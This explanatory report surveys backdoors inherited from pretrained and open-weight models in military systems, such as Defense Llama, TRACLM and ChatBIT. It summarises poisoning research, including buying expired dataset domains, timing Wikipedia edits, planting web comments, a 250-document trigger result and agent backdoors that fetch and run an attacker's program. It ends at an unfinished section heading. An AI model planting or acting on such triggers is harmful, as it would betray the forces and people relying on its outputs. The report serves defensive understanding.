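# Backdoors Inherited from Pretrained and Open-Weight Models in Defense Systems

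## What a backdoor in a pretrained model is

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behavior that someone planted and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. Backdoors matter to armed forces because military programs seldom train a model from scratch. They take one that a company, university or foreign laboratory has already trained on a large amount of general text or images, and adapt it with a much smaller amount of their own data. Anyone who trained or altered the original model had a chance to plant a backdoor in it, and the adapted model may inherit that backdoor.

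### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A modern AI model consists of a great many numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Microsoft's account of its backdoor research describes the weights as "large tables of numbers". The program turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by one table after another, and produces a prediction. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), while an image model may predict the type of vehicle in a photograph. Different weights produce different behavior. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "mention every unit in the report", so an engineer cannot read a model line by line like ordinary software.

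Training sets a model's weights. Developers start from random values, run the model on an example, measure the error in its prediction, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and developers compare the prediction with the actual next token. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use it in bulk. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Developers scrape much of that text from the web. Pretraining produces a base model, which people who work with images also call a backbone.

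Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A defense program that wants summaries of field reports might take a base model and train it on a few thousand reports, each paired with a good summary. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change. This takes a lot of computing power for a large model, and the program has to store a complete new copy of the model for every task.

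Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has become common. It leaves each original table of weights, W₀, exactly as it was and trains two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. For an input x the model then computes

W₀x + BAx

where the first term comes from the base model and the second from the adaptation. The saving is large. In GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 with 175 billion weights, a table can measure 12,288 by 12,288, which makes about 151 million numbers. If B and A are four numbers thick, they hold 98,304 between them. Hu and colleagues put the saved add-on for the whole of GPT-3 at 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for the model. This add-on is called a LoRA adapter. A user can keep it as a separate file or add BA into W₀ once and for all, and the merged model then looks like any other set of weights.

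Under either method, whoever trained the base model produced most of what the military program ends up running. With an unmerged adapter, all the original weights are still in the file, but a planted behavior may not work after adaptation because the adapter also changes the output.

### What the developer hands over

How much a buyer can check depends on how much the developer releases. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and the user sends it text and gets text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines closed models by the hidden procedure between input and output, which may involve several models and extra processing. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and the code needed to run them, then run the model on private machines, fine-tune it and examine the weights directly.

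People often call such models "open source", but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reserves that term for models released with their whole production workflow, including training data and source code. By that standard, OpenAI's GPT-OSS is only open-weight, because anyone may download and adapt it but OpenAI has not published the details of its training. An open-data model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights. The US research institute Ai2 (2025) released its Olmo 3 models with their full training set of 5.9 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss model of that name, identifies the exact version of every dataset that the developers used for training.

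Most downloadable models give the buyer the full weights but very little information about the data and code used to train them. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Of the 27 releases in their open-weight group, 23 met the criterion on training data size, one met the criterion on disclosing public datasets, and none gave access to the training code.

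Open data only partly closes that gap. NIST warns that poisoned examples may be very difficult to find in a large training set. Confirming that the published weights came from the published dataset requires repeating the training and comparing the results, which few organizations can afford.

### Triggers, and why acceptance tests miss them

A trigger can take many forms. NIST's example for images is a square of white pixels, and researchers have also used wearable items such as sunglasses and earrings. For language models the obvious trigger is a word or phrase, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lists long text templates, topics and cues in another language, and concludes that a trigger is better understood as a conditional pattern than as a single string. A trigger has to be rare in normal use, as NIST notes, or it would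 disturb the model's ordinary work and make users suspicious. Researchers call a language model a sleeper agent if it behaves normally until its trigger appears and then pursues a hidden and harmful behavior.

Suppose an army staff acquires a model that summarizes field reports, and its base model carries a backdoor. Whenever a report contains the phrase "late orchard inventory", the summary leaves out the 7th Bridging Company but is otherwise accurate and well written.

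Before accepting the model, the staff runs it on 2,000 old reports and has officers check each summary against its source. They pass 1,920 of the summaries, or 96%, which is what a clean model would score. None of the reports contains the phrase. If the phrase turns up by chance in one report out of every 100,000, the probability that a sample of 2,000 contains no such report is 0.99999 to the power of 2,000, or about 98%. If one did slip in, the officers would find 81 faulty summaries instead of 80, and the extra one would look like the rest, since summarizing models sometimes drop a name. The staff has run the test correctly, but the test only measures performance on ordinary inputs, where the model works normally.

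The other measurement needs the trigger. A tester who knew the phrase could insert it into 200 reports that mention the company and count the summaries that omit it. If 190 do, the attack success rate is 95%. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) writes the two quantities as plain fractions:

- attack success rate = triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears ÷ all triggered inputs
- performance on ordinary inputs, often called clean accuracy = correct outputs on inputs without the trigger ÷ all inputs without the trigger

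An attacker wants a high attack success rate without changing the model's ordinary performance. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that a backdoor that spoils ordinary performance is of little use because the owner would notice. The attack success rate also needs to be compared with how often the model behaves the same way without the trigger. If the army's model left out the 7th Bridging Company in nearly every summary, with or without the phrase, a rate of 95% would be evidence only of a bad summarizer.

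The buyer can therefore measure only one of the two numbers, unless they guess the trigger phrase. A typical small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows 125 trillion different three-token phrases. Trying a million of them every second would take about four years, and trying every four-token phrase at that rate would take nearly 200,000 years. The tester would also have to recognize the planted behavior, and a missing company name is easy to overlook. Phrases close to the trigger often work too, and some scanners use this to narrow the search, but an ordinary acceptance test does not search for triggers at all.

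### Two things that are not backdoors

A model can leave things out because of a bias nobody intended. Islam and Zaman cite audits of web text that found poor quality in some languages and filters that removed a disproportionate share of text associated with minority identities. A summarizer trained on such data might handle an allied army's unit names badly because it saw few of them. Such a bias needs no trigger, so it shows up in ordinary testing if the test includes enough reports of the affected kind. Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior without a trigger. Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for cases where further training makes a model less reliable at refusing harmful requests or leads it to refuse harmless ones.

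A backdoor differs from a bias in intent and in having a trigger, but a tester cannot always determine either from the model's behavior. NIST reports a finding that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. If staff noticed that a model's summaries omit the 7th Bridging Company whenever a report concerns orchards, the cause could be an accident of the training data, and they could not rule that out from the model's outputs alone.

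A backdoor in a model's weights is different from ordinary malware hidden in a model file or in the data attached to it. Such malware runs the attacker's code on the host computer when the model is loaded, and Microsoft treats it as a well-understood risk for which standard malware scanning is the first line of defense. A backdoor in the weights contains no code. It consists of numbers like all the others in the file, so a malware scanner finds nothing wrong with them, and a file format that can hold only numbers blocks malware but not the backdoor. The backdoor acts through the model's output rather than directly on the computer, so its reach depends on what people and other software do with that output.

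*SoK* (2025), a review of backdoor defenses, distinguishes three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, inserting malicious code into the training process, and altering the weights directly. In the second case, the malicious code runs on the developer's machines, and the customer receives only the resulting weights.

### Who could plant one

The developer of the base model can plant a backdoor most easily because it controls the data, the training code and the finished weights. It can insert the backdoor at any stage, test that it works, and check that ordinary performance has not suffered. A government that can give the developer orders can do the same.

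An insider at an honest developer needs much less than that. Write access to the training data, the code or the weights before release is enough, if the insider can also avoid being noticed by colleagues. NIST points out that the code includes third-party libraries and even the random number generator, so the insider may work for a supplier. Developers also hire large numbers of people to write example answers or rate the model's output. These workers have a weaker form of the same access, because they control only a slice of the later training data.

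Someone with no connection to the developer can still try data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to material that the developer is likely to collect. Some publishers of training sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content itself. NIST describes how an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace the pages behind them. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the original content, a short fingerprint that changes when the content changes, lets the developer detect the swap. The attacker has no access to the model before release, so they cannot test the result. They also cannot know whether the poisoned pages will pass the developer's filters, how much other text will surround them, or what training will follow.

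A re-uploader can also backdoor an open-weight model by downloading the genuine version, fine-tuning it on poisoned data or editing its weights, and publishing the altered copy under a plausible name. The attacker needs control of only a copy, but also needs some way to get people to choose it over the original. A LoRA adapter is even more convenient for this. Li and colleagues describe attackers who release a backdoored adapter on a sharing platform and wait for users to merge it into a clean base model. Comparing a download's hash with the one the original developer published reveals an altered copy, but not a backdoor that was already in the original.

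All of these attackers also need the trigger to reach the model in use. NIST observes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. An enemy who expects a staff to summarize captured documents can write the phrase into documents and let the staff capture them. An enemy who expects a drone's camera overhead can paint the pattern on a vehicle roof. If the trigger is a topic, the attacker does not have to deliver it, because the topic will come up by itself. However, the attacker cannot choose when that happens, and the buyer's testers may come across the backdoor first.

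## Where military programs use models that others trained

A backdoor in a base model can reach an armed force only if a military program adopts that model or one derived from it. Many programs adopt outside models, some by paying for access to closed models and others by downloading open weights. The US Defense Department does both.

### Closed models on American military networks

On July 14, 2025, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The department may spend up to $200 million on each contract.

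In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its whole workforce, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini. The department has cleared that version for Impact Level 5, a security category that includes controlled but unclassified information, according to the Air Force's Personnel Center (*ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The site added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. By then it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

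A former defense official told Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment in which the model runs, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. These security checks protect the system around the model, but finding a backdoor in the weights takes different tests.

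Closed models can run on classified networks too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists US defense contracts for language models. The list has Anthropic's Claude in a cloud for classified work from November 2024, through Amazon Web Services and Palantir.

### Models the US services host or adapt themselves

Before GenAI.mil, the services had begun building chatbots on downloaded weights. The Air Force Research Laboratory ran one called NIPRGPT as an experiment. According to a 2024 report on Nordot, the laboratory hosted open models itself but did not train them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* that the Air Force had decided to close NIPRGPT at the end of 2025 in favor of GenAI.mil.

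The Army kept its own chatbot, CamoGPT, alongside GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop (2026). CamoGPT had 75,000 users by August 2025 and runs on both the military's unclassified network and SIPRNet, a classified one. Its team has three service members and five contractors. One member told Comanse (2025), for *Army Intelligence*, that the team "does not train LLMs" and instead hosts models from companies like Meta, Google and Mistral. The Army also has a contract worth up to $49 million with Ask Sage for a second service, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* lists closed services from OpenAI and Google, Mistral, Llama and "several open-source LLMs" among the models behind the workspace.

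The Army's Research and Analysis Center did its own fine-tuning, as Ruiz and Sell (2024) describe in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*. During a large exercise, the center had used T0, an open model with 3 billion weights, to summarize documents on classified networks. T0 handled Army jargon poorly, so the center downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications and trained three base models on them in succession, calling the results TRACLM. The first base model came from Together Computer, and Ruiz and Sell chose it for its reputable source, permissive license and size. The second was Meta's Llama 2, and the third was Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI. For the third version, they also had another Mistral model write about 500,000 questions and answers from the Army texts, so one foreign company's models supplied both the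 starting weights and most of the material used to adapt them.

Until November 2024, the license for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, forbade military use. That month, Meta announced that US defense agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use the models (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). On the same day, Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, announced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for military planning and intelligence work.

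Scale AI built Defense Llama, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, mainly because the ordinary model refused too many military questions. In *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama'* (2024), Dan Tadross, who led the company's federal business, told DefenseScoop that an officer running an exercise does not want to read "You should seek a diplomatic solution". His team trained the model on military doctrine, humanitarian law and department policy, then used human feedback to adjust its tone. In the demonstration, a commercial model refused to answer which munition would destroy a hardened structure near a civilian building, while Defense Llama answered at length. Tadross said that some combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations, already had users on certain networks, but he would not name the networks or units. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) also offers the model for integration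 into command-and-control platforms, but this does not show whether anyone has integrated it.

US Special Operations Command uses Llama in SOFChat, a platform it launched with the startup Legion Intelligence. Meta (2025) says SOFChat produces intelligence reports 18 times faster but does not explain how the speedup was measured. Lockheed Martin put Llama into an on-premises tool that searches and processes company data (Lockheed Martin, 2024).

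FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, for use on devices with no network connection. They compared it with GPT-5, OpenAI's much larger closed model, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. Their model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. Some of the ties are weak evidence of equal performance. On the cyber operations set, which has only 142 questions, the fine-tuned model's error rate at medium effort was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but the result still counted as a tie.

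### Chinese military work on Llama and DeepSeek

Chinese researchers adapted Llama for military purposes while Meta's license still forbade it. The best-known result is ChatBIT. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* describes the model, which Zhang, Li and colleagues built at two Beijing universities and the Academy of Military Sciences, a research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They started from LLaMA-13B, gathered about 100,000 dialogue records online, and fine-tuned the model to answer questions about military intelligence drawn from public sources. They compared ChatBIT only with Vicuna-13B, another Llama fine-tune. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer.

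Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that ChatBIT's developers consider it ready for use in intelligence and operational support. Their evidence is slight, because they compared it with only one other model, using scores for matching wording, and there is no public sign that any unit uses it. Cheung also describes work on Llama 2 at two state arms companies. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC had the model choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which raised the simulated reward by 25 to 31%, and a group at NORINCO tested it making decisions for simulated troops. All of this is research, but if an American agency had planted a backdoor in Llama before its release, these laboratories would have downloaded it with the model.

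Chinese military interest has recently moved to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months for tools built on DeepSeek models, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes one unit that asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate, answer questions, analyze flight paths and compare images, and another that wanted DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles. It also reports that a PLA laboratory asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips to run research with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models.

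A procurement notice shows that a unit wanted something but doesn't prove that a working system arrived. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, and Reuters could not verify all of the tenders that Cheung and Lau had collected (Taipei Times, 2025).

DeepSeek is a domestic supplier to the PLA, but the PLA did not train DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau quote Chinese military analysts who worry that the open parts of DeepSeek's ecosystem expose it to adversarial manipulation. In response, supporters of wide use have proposed watermark tracing and independent verification.

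### Chinese weights in allied and Western systems

The clearest public case of an American ally using Chinese weights in defense work comes from South Korea. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the defense contractor Hanwha Systems, started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. They trained it on about 107 million tokens of US military doctrine and government documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers about doctrine and defense news, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. Another Qwen model wrote the worse answers in the military pairs. They updated all the weights rather than adding a LoRA adapter. The result is a research model that answers questions about American doctrine.

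There is very little evidence about fielded Western systems. No NATO armed force has publicly acknowledged fielding a system built on Chinese weights, but this is weak evidence that none has, because contractors can usually keep the base model undisclosed and buyers may have trouble identifying it independently. A phrase like "several open-source LLMs" could include models from any country. The evidence about Europe is hardly clearer. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) extended permission to use Llama to more allies in Europe and Asia, to NATO and to EU institutions, but it does not record what they built.

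### Detectors on drones

Military image models often start from a detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels them. The YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of open detectors is popular because its smaller versions run quickly on cheap hardware. Developers usually release these detectors already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and a military program can then fine-tune them on its own pictures.

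In combat, Ukraine uses models that others trained. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) covers a study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, who found that Ukraine retrains publicly available models on data from the front. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reports that much of the country's visual AI relies on open software such as YOLOv8. Bondar's report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that AI navigation often reduces the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. That estimate covers navigation as a whole, so it does not show how much an object detector such as YOLOv8 contributes.

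Academic research shows how much a detector's performance depends on the public images used to train it. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested ready-made detectors on military vehicles, before and after further training on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone photographs. The extra training improved results modestly on images taken from the air and worsened them on images taken at ground level. VisDrone contains no tanks, and a detector trained on it could box a tank's body but leave out the barrel. Another research paper, *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026), applied a later YOLO version to military objects in drone images, with thermal and night vision in mind.

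Outsiders can learn little about the software in enemy weapons. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has probably fielded a drone, the V2U, that picks its own targets. Ukrainian investigators who took captured examples apart found a Chinese circuit board carrying an Nvidia computing module, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Unlike a circuit board, a model's backbone has no label naming its maker.

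The table sorts the adapted models by how far the public evidence shows them in use.

| System | Base model | Who adapted it | Public evidence of use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Llama | Llama 3 | Scale AI | Users on undisclosed classified networks | DefenseScoop |
| SOFChat | Llama | Legion Intelligence | In service at US Special Operations Command | Meta |
| Ukrainian drone vision | YOLOv8 and other open models | Ukrainian engineers | Fielded in combat | DroneXL |
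| PLA tools | DeepSeek, Qwen | Mostly private contractors | Tenders, some contracts | McFaul and Bresnick |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b | EdgeRunner AI | Company test results | FitzGerald and colleagues |
| TRACLM | Together, Meta and Mistral models | US Army | Research | Ruiz and Sell |
| ChatBIT | LLaMA-13B | PLA-linked researchers | Research | Zhang and colleagues |
| Salute-LLM | Qwen3-8B-Base | Korea University, Hanwha Systems | Research | Park and colleagues |

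### Why programs start from someone else's weights

Armed forces have far too little text of their own to train a language model from scratch. Ruiz and Sell collected about 80 million tokens of Army publications, while even a small model of 3 to 7 billion weights needs trillions. The Army text was enough to teach an existing model some Army vocabulary, and fine-tuning the last TRACLM model took 26 hours on one workstation with four processors.

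Labeled images are scarce. Ukraine has more than 2 million hours of combat drone footage, but much of it comes from cheap analog cameras, and a person has to mark the objects in a frame before a detector can learn from it. A pretrained detector can already find objects, so the program can use its few labeled frames to teach the detector which objects matter. Bondar told DroneXL that the resulting systems can tell a tank from a person but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

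Programs also need models that work without a connection. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy a data center or cut the link to it, and that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. Running a closed model like Claude in a classified cloud keeps the data off public networks, but the model still depends on the data center and the link. A drone under jamming or a medic's laptop has to store the model's weights itself. Chinese military writers make the same argument for running DeepSeek on the device.

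### What the user can change, inspect and keep

Users of a closed model control little more than its input. Staff using GenAI.mil can write prompts and attach documents, but the developer chooses the weights that process them. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service but don't give the customer the weights. A program that has downloaded a model can train it not to refuse requests, as Scale AI did.

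Users of a closed model can test its answers but depend on the developer to check its weights. A military program that has the weights can search them for backdoors itself and run as many tests as its computers allow.

Downloaded weights also do not change. A program that tests a file in January can be sure it is running the same weights in June, whereas the developer of a closed model may replace it in between, and the January results would then apply to a model no longer in use. Developers also cannot take back weights that others have downloaded, so Meta could not withdraw its model when the Academy of Military Sciences ignored its license.

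Open-weight models are harder to fix when someone finds a backdoor. The developer of a closed model can protect every customer at once by replacing the weights on its servers, but each program that holds its own copy of an open-weight model has to learn of the problem, obtain a clean version, repeat its fine-tuning and deliver the new file to every device. Laptops that never connect to a network would be among the last to get it.

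## How a backdoor gets into a base model

A developer scrapes text from the web, pretrains a base model on it, trains the model further on example answers and human ratings, and then publishes the weights with the files needed to run them. An attacker can insert a backdoor at any of these stages, but the access required varies widely. Poisoning web text takes little more than an internet connection, while editing the weights takes write access to the weight file.

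### Scraped pretraining data

Anyone who can change a web page has some chance of changing what a model learns, but it is hard to know which pages a developer will collect, and when. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways around this problem.

Some publishers distribute datasets as lists of web addresses, so an attacker can poison the data by buying expired domains on those lists. Carlini and colleagues priced those domains for ten datasets. For LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or roughly 40,000. They also bought a few domains from each list and logged the visitors to see whether anyone still downloaded data from lists that were years old. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

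The other opening was Wikipedia. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. A bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have placed such edits in 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, and as many as 25.3% of those in one other language. A real attacker would reach fewer articles, because the estimate leaves out limits on editing speed and IP address bans. Carlini and colleagues also searched two image datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison them, and found none.

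Buying domains has become less useful since then. Six of the affected datasets now include image hashes, but three large datasets released after the paper still have none. Checking hashes also discards a lot of data, since websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so enforcing the check would have discarded more than half of the surviving images.

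### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, so the attack would get harder as models grow and train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, using the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time.

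Researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Each training set had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. Training each setup three times produced 72 models.

The planted behavior was a harmless one, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. To teach it, each poisoned document combined ordinary text with the trigger and random tokens. To test for the behavior, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they treated a rise of more than 50 as clear evidence of gibberish.

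The attack did not work reliably on any model with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. In those successful attacks, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the result.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share 0.00016%, or about one token in 619,000. The table compares this with the older assumption of 0.1%. Its last row does the same calculation for Ai2's Olmo 3, whose training set is far larger than any training set in the experiment.

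| Training set | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-weight model | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2-billion-weight model | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7-billion-weight model | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13-billion-weight model | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Olmo 3 (not in the experiment) | 5.9 trillion | 0.000007% | 3.5 million |

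If the number of poisoned documents needed stays near 250, developers cannot rely on a large training set to dilute the poison. A larger crawl helps the attacker because it includes more pages that someone could have altered. Filtering has to be nearly perfect, because a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would still let 250 through if the attacker had placed 25,000 in the raw crawl.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the number of documents was never the main obstacle to a real attack. Getting any particular document into a developer's dataset was harder, and an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Nobody knows whether the number of documents needed stays constant in models with far more than 13 billion weights.

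Continued training on clean text weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, from a published copy saved halfway through its original training, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they trained for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text alone. The rate fell slowly, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison, in a pattern they could not explain. In a related run, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch at first but soon stopped, which leaves a tester with fewer ways to find the backdoor by accident.

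Further training worked much better when it was aimed at the planted behavior. When Souly and colleagues taught the Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the attack success rate dropped almost to zero. But a developer who does not know about a backdoor would have no reason to choose that training.

Gibberish is about the simplest behavior to plant, and a user would notice it at once. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a behavior much closer to a real attack, downloading and running a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer.

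One trigger was the kind of folder name that would occur naturally on the target's own machines. With it, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests. The figure for the smallest model was 13.1%, and the attack grew stronger with model size. A rare string hidden in the agent's input worked on only 10.5% of requests for the largest model. Without a trigger, the models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

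These agents had read about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as the models in Souly and colleagues' 250-document runs. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, down from 20% in the matching run with the full amount. They ran this test only once, with the weaker trigger, so the minimum amount of poison needed for a complex behavior is still unknown, and there is no evidence yet that 250 documents would be enough. The command was also a fixed piece of text. Hu and colleagues did not test a behavior such as leaving one company out of summaries, which requires a model to recognize the company in many different sentences and write around it.

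### Poison in public comments

Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training set behind Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of that archive an attacker could reach by posting comments on other people's websites. They replaced existing comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 filters, without posting anything on real sites.

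Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. Software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attacker could get a comment into the final dataset through a page picked at random, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages there would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do this. Planting text in advertisements failed because the crawler does not record what they display.

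The figure of 250 may not apply to comments, though. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged under 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain far less poisoned text. Graf and colleagues used larger doses in their training runs and tested for a general preference for one company over another, without any trigger. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training text, a model with 1.3 billion weights favored the chosen company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training, the gap was 2.6 percentage points.

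A website's moderators may notice a flood of similar comments, but the model's developer is less likely to, because its filters judge each page as a whole and do not separate the article from the comments. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

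Searching the training text for suspicious behavior may miss poisoned data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens, though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data. The technique was meant to let a dataset's owner prove that someone had trained on it, but it could also hide a backdoor from a developer who reads every document.

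### Instruction and preference data

After pretraining, developers train the model on example questions with good answers, and on ratings in which people choose the better of two answers. These datasets are much smaller than the pretraining data and usually private. To poison them, an attacker has to work for the developer, for a contractor that writes or rates answers, or for a company that sells such data.

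Very few poisoned examples are also enough to plant a backdoor through fine-tuning. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The training examples that plant a backdoor need not look dangerous. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) paired a trigger word with a single word of agreement, so no answer in the dataset was harmful. After about 50 such examples, Llama models with 1 to 8 billion weights answered harmful requests that carried the trigger in up to about 80% of cases, roughly five times as often as without it. GPT-3.5 learned to agree but then usually stopped without giving the harmful answer, so the result also depends on how firmly the original model refuses.

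A backdoor can enter through ratings in a similar way. If a rater prefers harmful answers whenever a certain word appears, the model learns to give harmful answers in response to that word. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work that planted triggers through ratings alone.

In these experiments the backdoor usually makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. This matters less to a program such as Defense Llama, whose developers removed many refusals on purpose. But a contractor with the same access could write summaries that leave out a particular unit whenever a certain phrase appears. A program that buys summaries of field reports for fine-tuning would be directly exposed to this attack.

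A dataset of this size is small enough for people to read, but a spot check may miss the poison. If 50 examples in 10,000 are poisoned and a reviewer reads 200 at random, the chance of seeing none of them is more than one in three. A reviewer who does see one will notice only an odd word and a polite answer. Comparing the work of different contractors might reveal more, because one contractor's examples would share a word that nobody else used.

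Sometimes another model writes the training data instead of a contractor. A Mistral model wrote questions and answers for the Army's TRACLM, too many for anyone to check them all by hand, so the quality of that data depended largely on the Mistral model.

### Editing the weights directly

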